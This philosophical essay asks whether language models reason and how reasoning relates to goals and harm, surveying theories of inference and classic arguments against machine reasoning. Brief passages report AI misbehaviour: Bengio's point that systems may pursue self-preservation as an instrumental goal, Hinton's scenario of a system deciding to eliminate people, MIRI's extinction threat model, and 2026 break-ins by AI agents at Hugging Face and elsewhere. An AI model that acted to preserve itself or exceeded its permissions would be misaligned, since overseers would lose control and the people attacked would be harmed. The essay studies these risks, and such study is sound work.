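# Whether machines can reason, and what reasoning has to do with goals, action and harm

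## What is being disputed, and what do the words mean?

Philosophers have long asked whether a machine can reason, and the question is still debated in artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds computer systems for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. Descartes thought the answer was no. He allowed that someone might build a machine that imitates speech, but found it inconceivable that it could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Today the dispute is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it has become a dispute about safety as well as minds.

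Two opposing arguments recur in the dispute over whether machines can reason. Some people offer the reassurance that machines cannot be dangerous because they cannot really reason, while others warn that machines do reason and will therefore come to pursue aims of their own.

### Two arguments, three questions

*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in TechCentral.ie, makes the reassuring argument that language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity. Its reasons are that they have no mind, memory or mental model of the world, and that what the industry calls reasoning "is no such thing".

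Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran thousands of experiments on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear in larger models although nobody trained for them. They concluded that the models were following instructions and examples in the prompt, with help from memory and fluency. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argues that such a system needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and that it therefore has no emergent reasoning or autonomy and does not threaten humanity's existence. The University of Bath's announcement of the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

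Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom newspapers call the godfather of AI, is the best-known proponent of the alarming argument. He told CNN in August 2026 that as these systems get smarter "we're going to see more and more complex intentions they have" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). A theory paper, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), says that the newest AI systems already represent, evaluate and revise "their own goals".

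The dispute involves three questions: whether the system reasons, whether it has goals, and whether it can do harm. People who use the reassuring argument and people who use the alarming one both answer the question about reasoning, then treat that as an answer to a different question. The first group treats it as an answer about harm, and the second as an answer about goals, from which they expect harm to follow.

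Each argument depends on a premise that its users rarely state. The reassuring argument depends on the premise that only a system that reasons can do harm, which is easily confused with the different claim that a system that reasons is dangerous. Even if reasoning does make a machine dangerous, it doesn't follow that a machine that can't reason is safe, just as a house with no gas leak can still have dangerous wiring.

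The researchers who doubt that models reason mostly know this. Tayyar Madabushi names cheap, fluent fake news as the most pressing threat from the misuse of these systems. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, said that its results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The TechCentral.ie columnist calls a break-in by AI systems in July 2026 "extremely bad" and blames the industry's poor security. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, rejects the prospect of extinction by 2030, and the subtitle of Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, begins "AI is already causing harms". What these writers deny is one kind of harm, a machine turning on people of its own accord. That claim is worth arguing about, but it is much narrower than "it cannot be dangerous". (The Bath and Darmstadt experiments also predate OpenAI's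 o1, the system usually counted as the first reasoning model, so they cannot settle what its successors do.)

Underrating the systems also carries risks. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, worry about the popular picture of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine phrases by chance without understanding them. Someone who relies on that picture may underestimate what the systems can do, and so be more exposed to their risks and less inclined to ask for regulation. The title of Bariach's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* separates the question of whether AI has a mind from the question of whether it matters.

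The alarming argument needs the premise that anything that reasons well enough acquires goals of its own. Hinton's later statement does not quite claim this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a September interview in which he imagined an AI system asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit. In this example a person supplies the goal, and the system works out subgoals that nobody intended. Hinton's complaint about present systems is that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", which is nearly the opposite of having goals of their own.

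So the popular wording and the careful wording are about different things, and it takes some definitions to keep them apart.

### Reasoning about what is so, and about what to do

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as arriving at a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A single such step, from premises to a conclusion, is an inference. Philosophers dispute how much more a thinker must do for an inference to count as reasoning, but they have long agreed that there are two kinds of reasoning, which lead to different kinds of conclusion.

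Theoretical reasoning ends in a belief about what is true. For example, a woman sees dark clouds coming in from the west, remembers that such clouds usually bring rain, and concludes that it will rain.

Practical reasoning ends in an intention or an action. For example, a woman who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. In *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, Kasprowicz makes the same distinction between reasoning towards true statements and reasoning towards an answer to "What should we do?".

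Unlike predicting rain, deciding to take an umbrella depends on what the woman wants. If she likes getting wet, the belief that it will rain gives her no reason to take one, however good the reasoning behind it. Knowing that a system is good at theoretical reasoning is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. Advice is also hard to classify, because a chatbot that says "you should take an umbrella" is stating what someone else should do, given what that person wants, and that person still has to pick up the umbrella.

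### Three senses of "goal"

An *assigned goal* is an objective that a system gets from a person, an instruction or a training score. For example, someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, programmers build a chess program to win, or an employer tells a clerk to clear the backlog by Friday.

A *behavioural goal* is an outcome whose pursuit best explains and predicts what a system does. It can differ from the goal the system was assigned. An owner may assign a thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees but mount it directly above a radiator. The goal that best fits its behaviour is then to keep the air around its sensor at 20 degrees, while the rest of the room stays cold.

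Goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains behaviour, also varies between devices. Describing the thermostat as having a goal adds almost nothing to "the switch closes below 20 degrees", but describing the chess program that way adds a great deal. A player who has never read the program's code can still predict that it will exploit a blunder, often without seeing how.

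An *own goal* is an end that a system originates or endorses itself, if it can do so at all. A mother playing chess with her small son can decide to let him win, or decide that the game is not worth the evening. The chess program cannot consider either question. *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, a newsletter essay by dougsmith773158, traces this difference to Kant. On this account, a thermostat "pursues a kind of goal", but an autonomous being chooses its own ends. It can question whether something is worth pursuing at all, and act on what it decides.

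Nobody disputes that AI systems have assigned goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. People supply the destination and the constraints, and the system works out how to get there.

The surprises come from behavioural goals. *Goals Without Authors*, from the research organisation LawZero, describes a tendency of language models to act "as though they have goals of their own", which LawZero calls implicit agency. The words "as though" limit the claim to behaviour, which observers can test, and leave open what, if anything, the system endorses.

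Some behavioural goals may come about because they help a system reach other goals. Such goals are called instrumental, and Hinton's subgoals are of this kind. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that nobody gives a system the goal of survival, but that staying in operation helps it reach almost any other goal. Bengio adds imitation as a second possible source. Self-preservation is a pervasive theme in the human writing on which developers train the models, and imitating that writing may reinforce the goal.

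Showing that a system has its own goals requires a different kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. On his account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. Most current systems don't meet this standard because they get their goals from their designers.

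By this standard, the theory paper's phrase "their own goals" is premature. The paper describes loops in which a system perceives, evaluates, updates its goals and acts. But a driverless taxi that picks a new route around a closed road has also updated a goal, even though the passenger chose the destination. Revising subgoals is different from endorsing an end, and someone who thinks that the first develops into the second needs an argument for it.

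The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if researchers build it with present methods. A key point of MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is that such a system is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". This prediction is only about behaviour, so it could be true of a system that has no ends of its own in Kant's sense.

### From language model to AI agent

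A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to make it useful. A neural network is a layered arrangement of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, transforms the result and passes it on. Training consists in adjusting the weights, over millions or billions of examples, so that the errors shrink. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it:

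P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". To produce a whole passage, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Developers first train a language model on writing and code, often trillions of words of it. Millière and Buckner describe the result as highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it on sample conversations, and after that on responses that people have ranked.

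Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word. The argument overlooks later training, which aims at something other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped birds for reproductive success, yet birds navigate by the stars. Rejecting the argument does not show that language models reason, so someone has to examine the trained model to find out.

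A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. According to Kempt and Lavie, training often begins with worked solutions written by people, from which the model learns the format of step-by-step work, but the larger gains come from reinforcement learning.

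The score can come from human preferences. People rank solutions, developers train a second network to predict the rankings, and that network then scores large numbers of new solutions. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the work more reliably. For example, if the problem is 17 × 24, the model writes out several attempts, and a checker compares each final answer with 408. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of text that led to 408 more probable and the others less so. Over many harder problems, habits such as splitting a problem into parts or rechecking a doubtful step will spread if they raise the share of right answers, whether or not anyone demonstrated them. But if the checker looks only at the final answer, the score doesn't depend directly on whether the steps were sound.

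The intermediate text is called the chain of thought. It can help the model reach an answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, much as a person doing long division reads back the figures already on the page. Both papers cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that networks of the usual design can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write such text than when they must answer in a single pass. However, calling the text a "chain of thought" does not show that the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

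A model on its own only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model running in a loop, where software called a scaffold carries out the model's outputs as actions and returns the results to it. If the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and gives the model the contents as new input. A scaffold is ordinary code, but its design and the permissions people give it determine what the agent can access or change. Whether an agent can reason is therefore a question about the model, but whether it can do harm usually depends on the scaffold and the permissions as well.

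The dispute sharpened in 2026, when both kinds of system made news. In May, according to Quanta Magazine, a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who replied that people in the field have always "glibly applied" words like "reasoning" to very un-human-like processing, and that the blame for the hacking lies with the humans who failed to make the tests safe. A reader can accept her claim about the word without accepting her claim about responsibility for harm, and vice versa.

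## What does it take to reason?

Mitchell's complaint that people in AI use the word "reasoning" too freely assumes that the word has a stricter use. Philosophers have proposed several, which are easy to compare by applying each to the same simple example of theoretical reasoning. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives an example in which a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

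Everyone in the debate agrees that this man has made an inference, but they disagree about why it counts as one. The three sentences alone are an argument, a set of premises with a conclusion, which can exist on paper without anyone thinking about it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls an inference "a movement of thought". So a machine that prints the three sentences in order has displayed an argument, but whether it has also made an inference depends on how it got to the last sentence.

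### Reasoning as calculation

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is nothing but reckoning, a kind of adding and subtracting with names in place of numbers. A generation later, Leibniz hoped for an artificial language so exact that two people who disagreed could calculate who was right. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, turned the idea into a hypothesis about machines. They defined a physical symbol system as a device that stores expressions made of symbols and has processes for creating, copying and changing them. They proposed that such a system has everything needed for general intelligence, and that only such a system does.

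Suppose that a program stores R for "it rained last night" and R → W for "if it rained last night, the streets are wet". Whenever it finds an expression X together with an expression X → Y, it adds Y to the store, a rule logicians call modus ponens. The program matches the shapes of R and R → W to the rule and adds W. It would do the same if R stood for "the kettle boiled" and W for "the tea is ready". The great attraction of the view is that it explains how a physical object can follow logic, because the rule responds only to shapes, and matter can respond to shapes.

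By this standard, machines have reasoned since 1956, when a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw proved theorems in logic. Many people think the standard is too low, and John Searle argued that shuffling symbols by shape never amounts to understanding them. Reasoning models challenge the hypothesis for a different reason. Kempt and Lavie recall that many philosophers and some computer scientists thought manipulating symbols was the only route to human-level reasoning. Nobody writes rules like modus ponens into a language model, yet these systems now solve problems that people solve by reasoning.

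### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One thought can reliably lead to another without any reasoning. Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content. But he has not inferred the second from the first, and it would be odd to tell him that he had reasoned badly.

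On Boghossian's view, he lacks any opinion about how the two thoughts are related. Boghossian takes this idea from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, who described inferring as judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Since people also infer from falsehoods, and infer badly, Boghossian loosened the wording. His taking condition, which *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) quotes, is that someone infers a conclusion from premises only if he takes them to support it and draws it for that reason.

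The man with the shoes therefore has to take last night's rain, along with what he knows about rain and streets, to support the conclusion that the streets are wet. He also has to draw the conclusion because he takes them to support it. If a hypnotist had made thoughts of wet streets follow thoughts of rain, the man could have the same three thoughts in the same order without inferring anything.

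The taking condition explains several puzzles. Suppose someone says, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that the streets are wet." He seems to contradict himself, although rain and wet streets are compatible. If inferring includes taking the rain to support the conclusion, then his last clause denies the support he relied on when he said "so". Ulf Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* argues that this apparent contradiction is what needs explaining, and that the taking condition is plausible only because of it.

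Another puzzle comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody can infer it from them in one step. According to Boghossian, this is because nobody can see the axioms as supporting the theorem without going through a proof.

Boghossian also appeals to responsibility. People blame each other for jumping to conclusions, but not for bad digestion, which they don't control. He infers that reasoning must be something a person does, with an aim and a view about how to achieve it. He then rules machines out in a single sentence, saying that nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning and that at best we might hold its designers, builders or users responsible.

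This argument shows less than it seems to. Boghossian says he is stipulating that the inference he means is the kind for which we hold the thinker responsible. He allows that a simpler notion, a transition that is sensitive to content, may well cover what people call inference in animals and machines. His verdict leaves open whether machines make such transitions, and how well. Whether people hold a machine responsible also depends partly on the people, and could change.

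### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught logic and wrote the *Alice* books, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll's example came from geometry, but the argument works equally well with rain. The tortoise accepts that it rained last night, and that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He asks why he must then accept that the streets are wet. Achilles answers that if both premises are true, the streets must be wet. The tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as a third premise, and asks why he must accept the conclusion now. Achilles can only offer a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the streets are wet. The tortoise can ask the same question after each new premise, so they never reach the conclusion.

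The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is different from accepting one more premise. This is awkward for the taking condition, because "these premises support this conclusion" looks like something the tortoise would ask Achilles to write down. McHugh and Way point out that if taking is a belief that works as a premise, every inference needs either infinitely many premises or infinitely many earlier inferences.

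Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, sharpens the problem into a dilemma about what exactly the man takes to be so:

- Perhaps he takes something general to be true, such as that every step of this form is a good one. He then has to notice that the step from rain to wet streets has this form and conclude that it is good, and that is already an inference.
- Perhaps he takes something specific to be true, that these facts about rain support this conclusion about the streets. But people can make endlessly many inferences of the same form, so they can't keep a specific taking in stock for each. They must derive it from something general, and that is an inference too.

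Supposing that unconscious processes in the brain do the work does not help, because a brain cannot finish an infinite series of tasks any more than a person can.

Boghossian has offered two answers to this problem. In 2012, as Hlobil reports, he proposed treating rule-following as a basic notion that nothing simpler explains. By 2018 he thought that the most basic takings come from intuition, in which the reasoner just sees that the premises support the conclusion, without inferring it. To explain how a general state could then guide a particular step, he compares the reasoner to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The player acts on this intention without inferring anything.

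In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies replies that the tennis player does make an inference, though too quickly to be conscious of it. The player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left, he believes it is coming to his left, and so he plays one. This objection is good because Boghossian needs a case that is free of inference, and the case he picked has the same form as the inference about the rain.

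John Broome keeps the idea of following a rule but thinks he can explain it. In the passages Hlobil quotes, Broome says that following a rule means being disposed to act in a certain way and having that way of acting seem right to you. The man is disposed to believe that the streets are wet once he believes the premises, and the step would still seem right if he checked it several times. Broome counts this as implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion. Because a disposition isn't a premise, it doesn't give Achilles anything more to write down.

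Hlobil objects that an inference must involve more than a disposition and a feeling of rightness. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, and that person isn't being irrational. But there is something irrational about drawing a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it.

### Inference without taking

Wright's own response to the regress is to drop the taking condition. The regress shows that some movements of thought must occur without the thinker taking them to be in order. Once we admit that, he argues, we have no good reason to deny that everyday inferences can be like this. He replaces the condition with what he calls the Simple Proposal, which says that a thinker infers a conclusion from some premises when he accepts the premises and, for that reason, moves to accept the conclusion.

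He supports this with a comparison to action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain what she does. She doesn't also need to think that they give her a good reason to go. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

Wright admits two problems with his account. It now depends entirely on the phrase "for the reason that", which he has no analysis of. It also has trouble with people who make the same mistake again and again. Some people reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, and that since it didn't rain, the streets are dry. This doesn't follow, because a burst pipe could have made them wet. These people seem to be inferring, though badly, and Wright can't yet say what makes what they do inference.

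Smithies, and McHugh and Way, add that the taking condition asks too much of ordinary thinkers. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know by inference who is there, long before she has any concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian conjectures that children grasp a rough notion of "following from" at about three or four, but the toddler is younger than that. Adults do something similar. Someone goes to bed wondering whether a friend will call off a bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that the friend will.

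Smithies also attacks the example that made the taking condition attractive. Suppose the depressive believes, absurdly, that his having fun supports the conclusion that the world is full of suffering. Suppose also that this belief and the thought that he is having fun lead him to the conclusion by mere association, just as they might have led him to think he is the King of Spain. He takes his premise to support his conclusion, and he believes the conclusion because of that, but he hasn't inferred it. His thoughts lack the right kind of causal connection, and the taking condition doesn't specify what kind that is.

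The critics have the stronger argument. The taking condition describes careful, explicit reasoning well, and Wright agrees that thinkers sometimes satisfy it. But as a condition on all inference, it faces the regress and excludes too many clear cases. If toddlers can infer without any opinion about what supports what, a machine's lack of such opinions doesn't show that it can't infer.

### Rules built into the architecture

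In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give psychologists a testable account of the right kind of causal connection, which is in effect an updated version of the calculation view. They assume that thoughts have structured parts, as sentences do. A rule belongs to the architecture of a mind if, whenever a thought that fits the "if" part of the rule comes up, the mind produces a thought that fits the "then" part, unless something such as a memory limit or a blow to the head interferes. The mind doesn't need to represent the rule, so the tortoise's regress doesn't arise. A transition counts as an inference when it happens because the structure of the thoughts fits such a rule.

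Suppose a man believes that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Modus ponens is part of how his mind works, so he comes to believe that the streets are wet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast him with a system that has a fixed routine leading straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The system follows a rule, but that rule is only about rain and streets. It isn't a rule of logic, so the system couldn't use it to make the same kind of inference about other things, such as a kettle and tea.

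Inferences and associations also change in different ways. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that pranksters painted every banana he ever saw, will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Argument doesn't break an association between two things. To do that, a psychologist has to repeatedly present one without the other.

Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to notice it. This made q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. Mere association between p and q would not predict this difference. People seem to carry out modus ponens automatically, without reflecting on whether the premises support the conclusion.

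On this account, correct answers alone can't show that a machine reasons, because a system with enough fixed routines could get every familiar case right without using any logical rule. Unfamiliar content is a better test, but the best evidence would come from finding structured representations inside the system and showing that their structure causes the inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deliberately don't address whether the thinker's reasons are good, and some philosophers would object that this leaves out the most important thing.

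### Answering for what one says

McHugh and Way reject the taking condition but keep a weaker claim. They hold that someone who draws a conclusion is committed to his premises supporting it, even if he never thinks about whether they do, because drawing the conclusion is defensible only if they do. The American philosopher Robert Brandom bases his whole account of reasoning, known as inferentialism, on commitment.

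Brandom (2018) argues that anyone who makes a claim commits himself to it and becomes responsible for it. Other people may always ask what entitles him to the claim. Understanding the claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle him to it and what it rules out. On this view, reasoning is a skill exercised in conversation. The Philosophers' Magazine describes the norms of a discussion as leaving each speaker, at every stage, committed or entitled to some moves and barred from others.

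When a man says that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet, he is committed to the streets being wet even if he hasn't thought about them. He is not entitled to say that they are dry. If a neighbour asks how he knows that it rained, he has to give a reason, perhaps that he heard it on the roof, or take the claim back. If she tells him that the council covered the street with an awning yesterday, he has to give up the link between rain and wet streets or explain why it still holds.

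A sensor in the road could play a recording of "the streets are wet" whenever they are, and it would be more reliable than the man. But Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, holds that a reliable response applies a concept only if it is a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". On this view, the sensor doesn't apply the concept "wet", because nobody can ask it for its reasons.

A chatbot is a harder case, because people can ask it for reasons. It will give grounds for a claim, accept the claim's consequences and withdraw it under challenge, but it is doubtful whether the chatbot has committed itself to anything. A person who keeps going back on their word loses their neighbours' trust, whereas a chatbot can contradict itself in the next conversation and lose nothing. When a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer holds the shop to the promise rather than the chatbot. One could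 reply that commitment is a status people grant one another and might come to grant machines. In that case Brandom's account doesn't quite settle whether a chatbot reasons, since the answer depends partly on how people decide to treat it.

### Two proposals about language models

None of these philosophers was writing mainly about language models. Two recent papers are, and they give opposite advice about the word "reasoning".

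Kempt and Lavie advise keeping it. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that behaviour alone can be enough for this. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking through a problem aloud by trying a step, reviewing what it has written, and correcting itself. They consider this simulated reasoning to be real reasoning, though only one part of what people do. Children also learn to reason by copying others, and adults often use rules of thumb whose basis they couldn't explain.

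Kempt and Lavie accept that such reasoning is brittle. In the rain example, a model might reason correctly that the streets are wet because it rained overnight, then use the same steps to conclude wrongly that a covered arcade is wet too. Felin and Holweg argue that people have expectations about causes and can therefore dismiss a claim as impossible, while a language model has only patterns in data. Kempt and Lavie reply that a different kind of reasoning need not be worse, and that most people don't reason like Aristotle or Newton either.

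The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" is the weak point, because a student who copies out a worked solution produces the same lines as one who worked it out. Judging by behaviour whether a system reasons therefore requires testing it on problems whose solutions it hasn't seen, and the rain example is far too familiar to be such a test.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference". He means inference in the statistical sense of generalising from sample data, which in machine learning is much the same as prediction, rather than a single step of reasoning. He notes that definitions of reasoning usually mention thinking logically and systematically. Training only fits a language model's probabilities to data, so its output will follow logic as far as the data do, with no guarantee beyond that.

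Højer proposes two ways to measure how far a model does respect logic. Let x be a text containing premises and let y be a conclusion that follows from them by some rule, such as modus ponens. A model is consistent with the rule, up to an error δ, if for every such pair

P(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose that x gives the two premises about the rain and that the model then puts a probability of 0.97 on "the streets are wet". Its error on this example is 0.03. The other measure concerns changes t that make no difference to the logic, such as giving the premises in the opposite order:

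d( P(· | x), P(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of continuations. If the model's confidence in wet streets drops from 0.97 to 0.90 when the premises are swapped, ε is at least 0.07. An ideal reasoner would score zero on both measures.

The measures are useful, and Højer plans to try them on small models trained on artificial data whose logical structure he controls. His case against the word "reasoning" is less convincing. He describes a language model as a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on its present state. But an ordinary computer running a theorem prover is also a Markov process, and we still say that the prover applies modus ponens. The description is accurate, but it doesn't settle what the model has learnt. Højer also says that good scores would show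 only that a model's predictions are stable, so it is hard to see what result could change his mind.

### What a machine would have to do

Because these standards differ so much, the same machine can count as reasoning by one and not by another. A theorem prover, for instance, can calculate but is not accountable to anyone for its claims.

| Account | What a machine must do | What would show that it does |
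|---|---|---|
| Calculation (Hobbes, Leibniz, Newell and Simon) | Derive new expressions from old ones by rules that respond only to form | Its program, or a record of its working, contains the rule and applies it whatever the subject |
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | Take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that | Altering its view of what supports what, and nothing else, alters the conclusions it draws; for Boghossian's full notion of inference, people must also have grounds to hold the machine itself responsible |
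| Rule-following (Broome) | Have a settled disposition to take the step, and have the step seem right to it | It takes such steps dependably, approves them on repeated checks and rejects bad ones |
| Inference without taking (Wright, McHugh and Way, Smithies) | Accept the conclusion for the reason that it accepts the premises | It gives up the conclusion when it loses the premises and has no other grounds, and no irrelevant cause explains the step |
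| Built-in rules (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Move between structured representations because their structure fits a logical rule | The pattern carries over to unfamiliar content and responds to evidence, and experiments inside the system find the structure at work |
| Commitment (Brandom) | Undertake commitments and answer for them | It keeps track of what its claims imply and exclude, defends or withdraws them under challenge, and has some standing to lose |
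| Simulated reasoning (Kempt and Lavie) | Work through a problem in steps, using its own output, and reach something new | It solves problems whose solutions it hasn't seen, and finds and repairs its own mistakes |
| Statistical inference (Højer) | Predict text in a way that respects logical relations | Low values of δ and ε over many rules and rewordings, which Højer would still not call reasoning |

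## Is there a sound argument that no machine can reason?

On most of these accounts, we need evidence to tell whether a particular machine reasons. But for almost four centuries, people have also argued that no machine can reason, because of what a machine is. If any of those arguments is sound, we don't need to examine a language model to know that it can't reason.

### Descartes and Lovelace

In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument, which people can use in any situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He accepted that someone might build a machine that cries out when touched. But he thought that in practice nobody could fit in enough parts for it to act well in every situation, or to answer everything people might say to it.

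The premise about parts turned out to be false. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions, and modern computers work on this principle. Language models have since done much of what Descartes found inconceivable. Millière and Buckner report that these models reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

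Passing the test does not prove that a machine reasons, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up each reply in a database of every possible conversation. Because it has a separate entry for every occasion, Blockhead is the machine that Descartes thought nobody could build. It would always give a fitting answer without ever reasoning. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they can memorise only so much and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But we can't tell the two apart by fitting answers alone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in human-like text, much as people see faces in clouds.

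In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950, in the paper that proposed his test, that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. Lovelace's objection assumes that anyone who knows the instructions also knows everything that follows from them, but mathematicians knew the axioms of arithmetic long before they could prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

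Turing also suggested building a machine that learns, and said its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Reasoning models fit this description. When one solved a famous open problem in May 2026, nobody at OpenAI could have ordered it to write out the solution, because nobody had one. If the credit belonged to the people who trained the model, as a defender of Lovelace could still say, then teachers would deserve the credit for their pupils' discoveries.

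### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. The theorem is about formal systems, sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could print out theorems one after another. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, F cannot prove G, so G is true.

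Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is a machine. Then some consistent system F proves exactly those truths of arithmetic that she can establish.
2. F cannot prove its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So she can establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Critics reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is a complete description of her own mathematical ability, and is probably far too complicated for her to check. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if she is a machine, we should expect her not to be able to prove that F is consistent.

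People can feel sure of their own consistency and be wrong. Frege felt sure of the axioms on which he had based arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replied to such examples that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, and that what they finally settle on is reliable. But a mathematician can be reliable without being able to prove that a full list of everything she would ever settle on is consistent. The third step therefore remains unsupported.

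Even a sound version of the argument would prove less than it seems to. In *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher Hilary Putnam saw no principled reason why people must be Turing machines, even if they are purely physical. But he showed that a Turing machine could, in principle, reproduce everything a person says and does, because she lives for a finite time and other people perceive her words and actions with only limited accuracy. (He added that this explains little about her, since it is true of any physical system with a finite life.) So some machine could write down every proof that the mathematician ever writes, whether or not it has her ability.

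### Know-how

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday intelligence depends on know-how. Someone crossing a wet street shortens her stride without consulting a rule about friction, and a chess master often just sees the right move. Dreyfus held that nobody can turn such skills into a list of facts and rules. He concluded that computers would never have these skills, because they work only with facts and rules.

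Putnam's lecture gives a good example of the difficulty. As far as Putnam knew, nobody who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. Suppose that Ukuk, an Inuit speaker from Alaska, walks in. Past experience suggests that he will lose the ability to speak it. Any child knows that he won't, but it is hard to state the rule the child is using. Putnam saw two ways to give a machine this kind of background knowledge. Programmers could try to write it all down, which would take generations, or they could build a device that learns it from people, as a child does. He knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how to build such a device.

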